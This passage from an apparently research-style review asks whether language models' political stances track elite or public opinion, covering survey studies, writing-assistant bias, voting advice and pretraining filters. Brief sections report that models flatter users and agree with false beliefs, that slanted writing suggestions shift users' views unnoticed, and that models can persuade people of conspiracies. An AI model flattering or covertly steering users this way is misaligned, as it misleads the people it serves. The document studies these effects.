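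Paul Sniderman and colleagues challenged the conclusion itself in *The Fallacy of Democratic Elitism* (1991). In surveys of Canadian citizens and political elites, they found that elites from different parties disagreed with each other about civil liberties more than elites as a whole disagreed with citizens. The safety of civil liberties therefore depends more on which party's elites win power than on what elites believe on average. For the same reason, a language model that matched "elites" on civil liberties would have to match some parties' elites much better than others.

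Larry Bartels goes further in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), arguing that leaders, not citizens, are mainly responsible for democratic decline in Europe. Public attitudes in Europe, such as views on immigration and satisfaction with democracy, changed little while commentators were describing a populist wave. In Hungary and Poland, voters elected conservative parties that had not campaigned on dismantling democracy, but whose leaders then weakened the courts and independent media. Raines and colleagues likewise described governments in Hungary, Poland and Romania as challenging the rule of law.

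A defender of the older view could reply that many Hungarians and Poles re-elected these governments after seeing what they did. Bartels's evidence also doesn't contradict the old surveys, because it concerns what leaders in office did, while Stouffer and McClosky measured what community leaders and party activists said. But it gives us less reason to expect that leaders who support democratic rules in a survey will follow them when doing so would mean losing power. A model's stated support for democracy is similarly limited as evidence of how the model would behave.

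### Rule by experts and referendums

It is less clear which side is the democratic one when the question is about rule by experts or direct votes. Someone can support free elections and still want central bankers to set interest rates, or distrust elected politicians and want citizens to decide major laws themselves. In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether various systems would be good ways to govern. In the median country, 66% said yes to direct votes by citizens on major issues, 49% to decisions by experts instead of elected officials, and 26% to a strong leader free from interference by parliament or the courts. Many people must have approved of both experts and direct votes, which conflict if the experts and the voters disagree.

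Decision-makers have reason to be less keen on referendums than the public. Raines and colleagues list referendums that checked European integration: Denmark in 1992, Sweden in 2003, France and the Netherlands in 2005, Ireland in 2008 and Britain in 2016. Governments had backed the losing side in these votes. This history suggests a gap between elites and publics over direct democracy, but measuring it requires asking both groups the same question.

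Elites have more faith in the existing system than the public does, but most still distrust politicians. In the Chatham House survey, 79% of people in positions of influence gave the EU at least 5 out of 10 for how democratic it was, compared with 64% of the public. Yet 51% of them disagreed that politicians care what people like them think, as did 74% of the public. Since majorities of both groups held this view, a model that expressed it would not clearly be reflecting the public's opinions rather than those of elites.

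### Models' answers on democracy and civil liberties

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of Llama and Mistral, on 89 statements. One of these, from the World Values Survey, was that it is good to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. The researchers used three versions of each statement (the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite) with ten different introductions, and ran every combination three times, which produced 88,110 answers. Post-trained models leaned left overall, although the scores often changed considerably with the wording.

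Including the opposite statements reduces the effect of a tendency to agree with everything. But Faulborn and colleagues had to label every statement as left or right to combine them in one political score. Opposition to an unchecked leader doesn't belong to either side, since liberals, socialists and mainstream conservatives can all share it. If support for such a leader counts as right-wing, a model that rejects it will seem more left-wing than it is. To learn about democracy from this test, researchers would have to report models' answers to the strong-leader item separately and compare them with those of the public and decision-makers.

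Zhou and colleagues offer indirect evidence on how models' answers relate to democracy. They ranked countries by how closely a model's answers matched those of each country's respondents, then compared that ranking with rankings by political rights, schooling, income and other measures. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Model | Political rights | Average schooling | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
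| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

For all five models, the match followed a country's political rights more closely than its education or wealth. This fits poorly with the idea that models mainly reproduce the views of rich and educated societies. But free countries also differ from unfree ones in religion, history and other ways. The match covers the whole survey, not just its questions about government, so a model could match democracies well because it gives liberal answers about family life.

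In the same study, Zhou and colleagues ran one of the few tests that bear on civil liberties. They had three models judge whether each survey answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and took the majority vote. By this measure, 11.9% of GPT-4's answers and 15.6% of BLOOM's contained at least one violation, with the other three models tested in between. Violations of political rights appeared in 5.1% to 7.1% of answers, and violations of freedom of thought, expression and belief in 1.1% to 1.4%.

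The low figures for free expression don't necessarily mean that the models strongly support it, because most of the survey's questions are about other subjects. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were also both judges and test subjects. In a check of 150 answers, their verdicts matched the researchers' final ones about 91% of the time. That agreement is high, but the remaining errors could be as large as the differences between models. The study did not put human respondents' answers through the same procedure, so it can't show whether the models were more protective of civil liberties than the public, as Stouffer's community leaders were.

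The votes in Congress provide a hint about newer models. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models fell between the parties on the main left–right dimension but were more liberal than the typical Democrat on a second one, which political scientists usually interpret as civil rights and social justice. Democrats and Republicans overlap a good deal on this second dimension, so it is a less reliable guide to a model's politics than the first. Civil rights in this sense also differ from the civil liberties Stouffer studied, since a person can favour strong laws against discrimination and still want to silence an unpopular speaker.

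There is even less to compare on experts and referendums, because no study appears to report models' default stances on these questions alongside the answers of both decision-makers and the public. The Swiss study of 48 federal referendums tested how models would vote, but not whether they would support letting citizens decide the matter. A model could vote with the majority every time and still answer that parliament or experts should make such decisions.

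## Whether the pattern appears in ordinary use

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to explain tariffs, draft a letter to a newspaper or compare two candidates than to answer a questionnaire, and the chatbot can often draw on their earlier conversations. A model whose survey answers lean towards the opinions of graduates or experts may not show that lean in these tasks, since a model can favour one side in multiple-choice answers and the other in free text.

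Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics vary with how researchers ask. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites figures between 8% and 40% for the share of American adults who have used AI for election information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 13% of eligible voters in Britain used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election to find information relevant to their choice.

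### Political writing in Sweden

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested how six models help with political writing in Swedish, shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 policy proposals from three voting-advice websites, which match people to parties by their answers on policy, and added ten items of their own. They paired each of the 107 items with each of 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a speech or a tweet, and framed each request in three ways: neutral, favourable to the proposal and hostile to it. This produced 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in total.

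Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated every text on a five-step scale from +2 (entirely in favour of the proposal) to −2 (entirely against). The researchers averaged the scores for the neutral prompts and compared them with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The table gives the average distance for three of the models, from 0 (identical positions) to a maximum of 4. DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had results similar to Claude's.

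| Party, from left to right | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's conservative party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as evidence of centrism.

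However, the scoring makes such a result likely. The voting-advice sites record a party's answer as −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to the party with the fewest emphatic answers. All the distances in the table fall within that range. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its distances depend heavily on how emphatic each party is.

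The neutral prompts may not have been neutral either. The researchers' example asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. A model that argues for whatever proposal it is given will support both left-wing and right-wing ones, and so will end up somewhere in the middle of the political spectrum.

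Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model received the same prompts. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It also opposed a third legal gender and was more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens and of life sentences for teenagers. In the press release, Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer to his own views. A single model classified the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking a sample of 540 by hand.

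The Swedish results give little support to the idea that models reproduce graduates' opinions, but they don't refute it, because they compare models with parties rather than with voters of different education levels. The Social Democrats traditionally rely on working-class voters, so even a clear lean towards them would be weak evidence that models match educated people.

American results look less centrist. *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2026), the source of the Swedish writing tasks, tested ten models on 212 issues in English. On a subset of those issues, all ten were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Swedish politics being further left than American politics may explain the difference. The number of parties probably matters too, because a model that differs from both American parties still has to be nearer to one of them, while Sweden has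 several parties near the centre.

Models mostly dropped their default stance when a user asked for a particular side. Across the six models, 83% to 93% of texts took the favourable side when the prompt requested it, and 97% to 99% took the hostile side when the prompt requested that. A default stance therefore matters mainly to people who ask open questions.

### Memory and flattery

The Swedish researchers tested models without any chat history. Princeton CITP instead tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the American midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent election questions from their accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

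The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the difference between the two answers without memory shows how much variation to expect by chance. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing the memory setting. Any constant lean in the judges should mostly cancel out, because the study compares answers given to the same person.

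Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If the shift is the same for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get answers about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than without memory. The effect is small and easy to miss, because the answers differed mainly in emphasis and little in their sources or tone. ChatGPT explicitly recommended a choice in only 2 of 576 answers about whom to vote for. The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. It may slightly understate personalisation, because even with memory off a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location.

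Personalisation should weaken any match between a chatbot's answers and elite opinion when the user doesn't share that opinion. A retired steelworker who has complained about imports might get a more sympathetic account of tariffs than an economics student would. But the results so far concern users' political party, not their education, and the shift they show is too small to remove a strong default stance.

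Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, pulls in the same direction. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) describes a study in Science in which nearly a dozen leading models took the user's side in personal conflicts 49% more often than humans did. If humans sided with the user 40% of the time, the models would do so about 60% of the time. Making a chatbot friendlier seems to worsen the problem. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that five models retrained to sound warmer made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. If someone believes something that experts reject, a flattering chatbot is less likely to tell them so.

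Findings about quarrels with friends may not apply to policy questions, though, and these studies don't measure how often chatbots give way on politics. Tappin also argues, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, that judging flattery requires comparing it with what users would have done otherwise. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot may ask a friend who agrees with them even more readily.

### Dan Williams on chatbots and expert influence

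The philosopher Dan Williams thinks that chatbots will on balance move opinion towards expert views despite such problems. He argued this in the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published on 3 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the essay as the origin of the word "technocratising" in this debate.

In passages that Roper quotes, Williams says that social media weakened the editors and other gatekeepers who had kept many popular opinions out of view. Voters then saw those opinions more often, and people who shared them could organise more easily. On this account, populism gained support because elites lost control over what people heard, not because viral falsehoods brainwashed anyone.

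Williams expects chatbots to have the opposite effect partly because of how companies make money from them. Social media platforms sell attention, so divisive posts are good for business. AI companies compete to sell expert-level answers, and answers that are false or highly partisan can damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits.

Chatbots may also be better than human experts at conveying expert views. Hvylya's *Anti-social media* recounts that they can apply vast knowledge to one person's question and answer follow-ups without getting tired. Williams thinks that people resist experts partly because being corrected by one feels like a loss of status, and that a polite machine avoids this. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* adds that the essay compares chatbots to the expert bureaus that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for citizens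 and policymakers.

Williams expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to voters' preferences would do far more to reduce right-wing populism. According to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, he also concedes that chatbots make mistakes, flatter users and might reduce the diversity of ideas, but argues that they only need to be better than social media. Roper objects that society would exchange one set of gatekeepers for another, since a few companies control the models.

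Another problem is that the argument groups different elites together. Williams contrasts popular opinion with the "technocratic progressivism" of a liberal establishment that includes graduates and decision-makers as well as subject experts. A chatbot could bring people closer to scientists' views on vaccines but only closer to liberal graduates' views on immigration.

### The Financial Times simulation

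In a Financial Times column published later the same month, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect by combining real survey data with conversations between models. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* describes most of the method.

Burn-Murdoch began with 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study and created simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people. Half received a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans, and the others no political background. Polling by YouGov on which partisans prefer which chatbot determined how he assigned users to chatbots. Each chatbot then discussed each topic several times with these users. The last step was a calculation, which the technologist James Rosen-Birch sets out in UnHerd (2026):

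new position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

All the chatbots moved hardliners on both sides towards the centre on average, though Grok's centre was further right than the others'.

Much of this result follows from the formula. In an invented example, opinions run from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and a chatbot's own position is 40. The table shows where three users end up if the chatbot never adapts to them and if it flatters them by answering halfway between its position and theirs.

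| User's starting position | After a chatbot that always answers 40 | After a chatbot that goes halfway to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 88 | 94 |

The distance between the two extreme users falls from 100 to 80 with the first chatbot and to 90 with the second. It would stay at 100 only if the chatbot agreed completely with everyone. The formula moves every user towards the chatbot's answer, so hardliners become more moderate whenever that answer is less extreme than their own. Burn-Murdoch measured where the chatbots' answers lie but assumed that users move towards them.

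Rosen-Birch first objects that nothing supports the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch had cited a large experiment in Science, but researchers in that experiment told models to persuade people, which chatbots don't normally do when someone asks about taxes. The experiment also compared several persuasion strategies and did not find a uniform shift of 20%. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information persuaded best, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

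The objection is right that the effect could be tiny, though a smaller weight would still move each user in the same direction. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes another experiment that allows a rough estimate of the weight. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. If these voters started near 0 and the chatbot's position counts as 100, the weight is about 2% to 4%. It could be larger on an unfamiliar issue, because people hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies.

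Small differences in the weight matter a lot if the effects of conversations accumulate. If every conversation had the same effect and none of it wore off, a weight of 20% would leave 11% of the original distance between user and chatbot after ten conversations, while a weight of 4% would leave 66%. These figures are not forecasts, because the effects in the 2024 experiment had weakened a month later.

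Rosen-Birch also objects that simulated users are not people, and that one model's success in convincing another is weak evidence about persuading humans. But by his own account of the method, the formula shifted every simulated user's opinions, so none of them had to be convinced. The objection is stronger against the earlier steps. Besides making a group's opinions too uniform, personas may express them more clearly than a real person would. Real users might ask vaguer questions and get different answers.

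The third objection, that the column ignores flattery, is less fair. Burn-Murdoch wrote that the moderating effect remained after he accounted for flattery and for which partisans use which chatbot, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. Princeton's results are consistent with this, since months of stored conversations moved ChatGPT's answers only slightly towards the user's party. But a persona in a short conversation is a weak test of flattery, and a user who argues back for an hour might get much more agreement. Burn-Murdoch doesn't appear to have published a reply to Rosen-Birch.

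The analysis of conspiracy theories depends least on these assumptions. Burn-Murdoch found that people who post on social media are more likely than the whole population to believe claims about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, while chatbots almost never agreed with such claims. The chatbot finding comes directly from what the chatbots wrote, and it fits Williams's argument well.

### Experiments with real people

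Trials show that chatbots can move people's opinions towards those of experts, but also in other directions. DiGiuseppe's *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral* examined economic beliefs that are popular with the public but that most economists reject: that governments should budget like households, that protecting trade is beneficial and that capitalism is zero-sum. In a pilot with 500 Americans, people revised these beliefs after discussing them with a language model. Telling them that the model favoured the other party weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. This is the closest experimental support for Williams.

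The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found this in three experiments with models that argued for conspiracy theories as well as against them. A model's ability to persuade therefore doesn't by itself move people towards expert views. The effect depends on what the model argues for, which makes its default stance and its developer's decisions more important.

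Hruschka and Appel (2026) found in two experiments that talking with a chatbot that argued against people's opinions made those opinions less polarised. A chatbot that takes whichever side the user opposes can have this effect without drawing on any expert consensus, so reduced polarisation isn't evidence of expert influence.

A model can also shift people's opinions without debating them. In an experiment summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, participants wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, most didn't notice the bias, and warning them made no difference. This is relevant to the Swedish results because a slanted draft speech or essay may influence the person who asked for it as well as its readers.

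*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain in which conversations with AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the web. If chatbots replace social media feeds, as Williams supposes, that could be an improvement, but opinion may hardly change if they replace search engines. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits because people will go on consuming little political news.

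### Advice on how to vote

A model's own stance could affect the voting advice it gives, but the evidence suggests that other things can matter more. During Japan's February 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI 36,300 invented voter profiles and asked which party each voter should support. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that changing a profile's policy positions moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing its demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7.

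The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning profiles, although other parties held similar positions. The researchers attribute this to web access, because the party's newspaper is free online while Japan's main news organisations block AI companies' programs from reading their sites. When a profile included no policy positions, three of the five models mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party. The apparent left-wing bias came largely from the models having more access to a party newspaper than to the established press.

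*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) instead used the opinions of 6,022 real voters in Germany's 2025 election. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. Gemini wasn't given their education or class, but the paper is unclear about whether it was given their votes. The researchers then compared the party Gemini recommended for each person with the one that person had chosen.

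They measured the match between a voter and a party as

congruence = −(sum over the three issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. The party positions come from a survey of political scientists. For example, a voter might give immigration an importance of 5, climate 3 and taxes 2. A party that is 3 points away on immigration, 0 on climate and 1 on taxes scores −(15 + 0 + 2) = −17. A party that is 0, 2 and 3 points away scores −(0 + 6 + 6) = −12 and is the better match, even though it is further from the voter on climate and taxes.

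For just over half of the voters, the party Gemini picked was a better match than the one they had voted for. It was the same party for just over a third and a worse match for about 12%. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least formal education had a predicted gain 32% larger than people with the most, and those with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most.

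A model whose default answers are closer to graduates' opinions can still be most useful to people without degrees. When users state their own preferences, the model needs only accurate information about where the parties stand, which less educated voters are more likely to lack. Existing voting-advice websites mostly attract young, educated people with a strong interest in politics, so a chatbot might also reach more of the people it could help.

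Gemini's errors don't look like those of an educated liberal either. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, although the AfD had the best congruence score for about 19% and only 15% had reported voting for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whose best match was another party on the right. The left-wing party Die Linke received under 2% of recommendations, although it was the best match for about 5%.

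Gemini's recommendations fell short of the best available party by about the same amount at every level of education. Less educated voters gained more because their actual votes had matched their survey answers less well. They may have misjudged the parties, but they may also have cared about things the three issues leave out, such as pensions or a candidate's honesty.

Some of the gain could also be an artefact, because the same survey answers are used both to make the recommendation and to score it. If someone answers carelessly, Gemini's choice will fit those answers better than the person's actual vote does, even if the vote reflects their views more faithfully. People with little interest in politics tend to give less stable answers, so this would exaggerate their gain most. Researchers could check this by surveying the same people again and scoring the original recommendations against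 the new answers.

No voter in the study received advice, and few people would describe their politics to a chatbot as numbers on a scale. More often they would first ask what immigration does to wages or whether a carbon tax works, and form an opinion from the reply. A model's default stance could affect that reply and so change the preferences on which a later recommendation is based. ChatGPT almost never told the Princeton participants how to vote, so any elite bias would probably have the most influence through its explanations of the issues.

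## What the pretraining text contributes

The simplest explanation for an elite lean in models' answers is that educated people wrote a disproportionate share of the text the models learned from, and that their opinions carry over into the models' answers to survey questions. There is reasonable, though mostly indirect, evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the second.

### Who writes the text

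Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers add books, encyclopedias, computer code and academic papers. Few web pages state their author's education, so researchers have mostly relied on what they know about the contributors to particular sites.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, reviewed the sources behind early language models. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and are less likely than other people to live in rural areas, and a small number of them write most of its content. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 (2019) from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. In an open replica of that training set, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents,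 and the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times supplied the most.

None of these figures measures education, and educated people don't always have high incomes. Most journalists have degrees, but the median salary of American reporters and news analysts was only $35,950 in 2020. A model that learned its opinions from newspapers could therefore share the opinions of graduates but not those of the well off.

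Websites' descriptions of their owners give a broader picture. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected these descriptions from the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among individuals who named an occupation or other role, more than half named one in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. Production, social services, computing and education came next. These are mostly professional or creative jobs, but the sample favours people who need to advertise, such as photographers and therapists, over people with less reason to put up a page about themselves, such as civil servants and factory workers.

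Academic papers are the one large source whose authors almost certainly have degrees. They make up about 14% of the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all its training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), another 76% is ordinary web pages, and most of the rest is code and mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks directly supply just 0.04%. The academic share is harder to interpret because the papers are mostly scientific, and a chemistry paper contains little about its author's views on immigration or taxes.

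Many recent open corpora are almost entirely English because their developers remove everything else. Olmo 3's developers kept only pages that a language-detection program identified as containing English. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb, a widely used corpus of 15 trillion tokens (the text fragments that models process), keeps pages that such a program scores at 0.65 or more out of 1 for English. Other corpora are multilingual. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that aimed for about 20 trillion tokens of Japanese, English, Chinese, Korean and code. Commercial developers rarely publish the languages of their training text, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of English for the most widely used chatbots.

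### What the early quality filters kept

Wikipedia's editors have influenced pretraining data more because developers used their articles to select other text than because the articles were themselves included. Quality filters rely on examples of good writing, and for years developers took many of those examples from Wikipedia.

The filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, shows how this works. The developers collected text they considered good (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) and a random sample of Common Crawl. They then trained a simple statistical model to tell the two apart. It gives every word or short phrase a weight, positive if it is more typical of the good text and negative if it is more typical of the random pages. For a new page, it adds the weights up to a total s and converts that into a score, with the same kind of formula that predicts raters' choices from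 reward-model scores:

P(high quality) = 1/(1 + e^−s)

Pages with higher scores are more likely to enter the training text. The score measures only how closely a page's words resemble those of the examples, not whether the page is true or well argued.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because each school has a postcode, which let them look up local house prices and the share of adults with degrees. Schools in richer, more educated and more urban places had higher average scores, as did schools in counties that leaned Democratic.

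Each of these effects was modest on its own. In a regression on 968 schools, a school's average score was one percentage point higher for every 17 percentage points more of local adults with degrees, every 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas, or every doubling of house prices. Combining these effects, the regression predicts that a school in a wholly urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than one in a wholly rural area where 15% have degrees and a typical house costs $100,000. But all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

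An article's topic made a bigger difference to its score than where the student lived. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so students in richer areas may have scored higher partly because they wrote more about national politics and less about school events.

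The filter's scores also had little to do with knowledge. News outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about as well as reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on the essay question. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored worse than fan fiction. If this filter pushed GPT-3 towards the opinions of educated people, it did so by selecting text with their style and subjects, and there is no sign that it selected better-informed text.

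Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, including a version of GPT-3's, on the websites in their collection. They looked at which pages scored in the top and bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, each figure in the table would be about 10%.

| Examples of good text | Roles most often in the top 10% | Roles most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) | Home inspector (33%), realtor (24%) |
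| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%), game designer (39%) | Home inspector (31%), residential specialist (27%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) | Quilter (25%), home inspector (24%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%) | Wedding planner (21%), home inspector (20%) |

The filters mostly sorted pages by topic. Reddit users link to pages about games, and Wikipedia has many articles about opera singers. Lucy and colleagues found that people in less prestigious occupations had more pages removed, but the relationship was small. The roles that lost the most pages are not especially poorly paid, since estate agents can earn more than essayists. The filters seem to have favoured cultural and intellectual work more than wealth.

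Two other results don't fit well with an elite bias. The filters kept individuals' pages more often than those of organisations, which have more money for editing, and a country's filter scores had no significant relationship with its GDP. Pages from Asia were removed more often, but largely because of the language-detection programs. One of these programs was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages it removed mixed languages, and others were in English but contained names that the program did not recognise as English.

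### Filters for educational text

Developers have since changed both the examples and the judge. To build FineWeb-Edu, the best-known "educational" corpus, they used Meta's post-trained Llama 3 70B to rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 reduces FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, or about 9%.

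Developers still use this approach. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that takes its web text from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. DCLM's filter selects text that resembles instructions and answers. The LLM-jp-4 developers scored all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents for educational value. The two kinds of filter keep different text. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that DCLM has more varied and conversational writing than FineWeb-Edu, and that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well.

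People without degrees write useful explanations too, but a filter for educational text also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. That is a large effect for a filter that accepts so few pages, although the rewriting may also have made some pages clearer and so more useful for learning.

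Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found a sharper effect for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It appeared in about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of the share. Thirteen of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to remove text in this variety than text in mainstream white English. The exact shares are doubtful because the program that identified the variety made many mistakes. Native speakers who checked a sample found no features of the variety in more than half of the texts, some of which were lists of rappers' names. But the study used the same program on both corpora, so the share is probably lower in FineWeb-Edu.

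Olmo 3's developers instead sorted pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science, and then ranked them by quality within each topic. A page about home repairs is therefore ranked against other pages about home repairs rather than against the New York Times, which should remove much of the topic effect that Lucy and colleagues found. In the developers' example, they drop the lowest-ranked 40% of a topic's pages and include each page in the top 5% seven times. They also greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software because this improved test scores.

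This filter's examples of good text were conversations with chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Post-trained models wrote most of the chatbot replies in such collections and also produced the ratings used to build FineWeb-Edu. Existing assistants therefore influence what text goes into training the next base models. If those assistants rate the writing of educated people more highly, some of the effect of post-training could reach new models through their pretraining text. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

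### The political content of the corpora

No study reports the education of the people who wrote a whole corpus, but *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined the politics of four corpora. It used two language models to label samples of 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each corpus as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Corpus | Model trained on it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
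|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main stage | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere, though about 95% of documents are neutral. The classifiers' labels probably understate the imbalance. On a test set of news articles, the classifiers correctly labelled 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral.

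Quality filters don't appear to be the main cause. The researchers describe the Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the four corpora, yet these have the highest ratios. This is evidence against the idea that filters turned a politically balanced web into a left-leaning corpus. It doesn't prove that filtering makes text more balanced, because the corpora also differ in age and sources.

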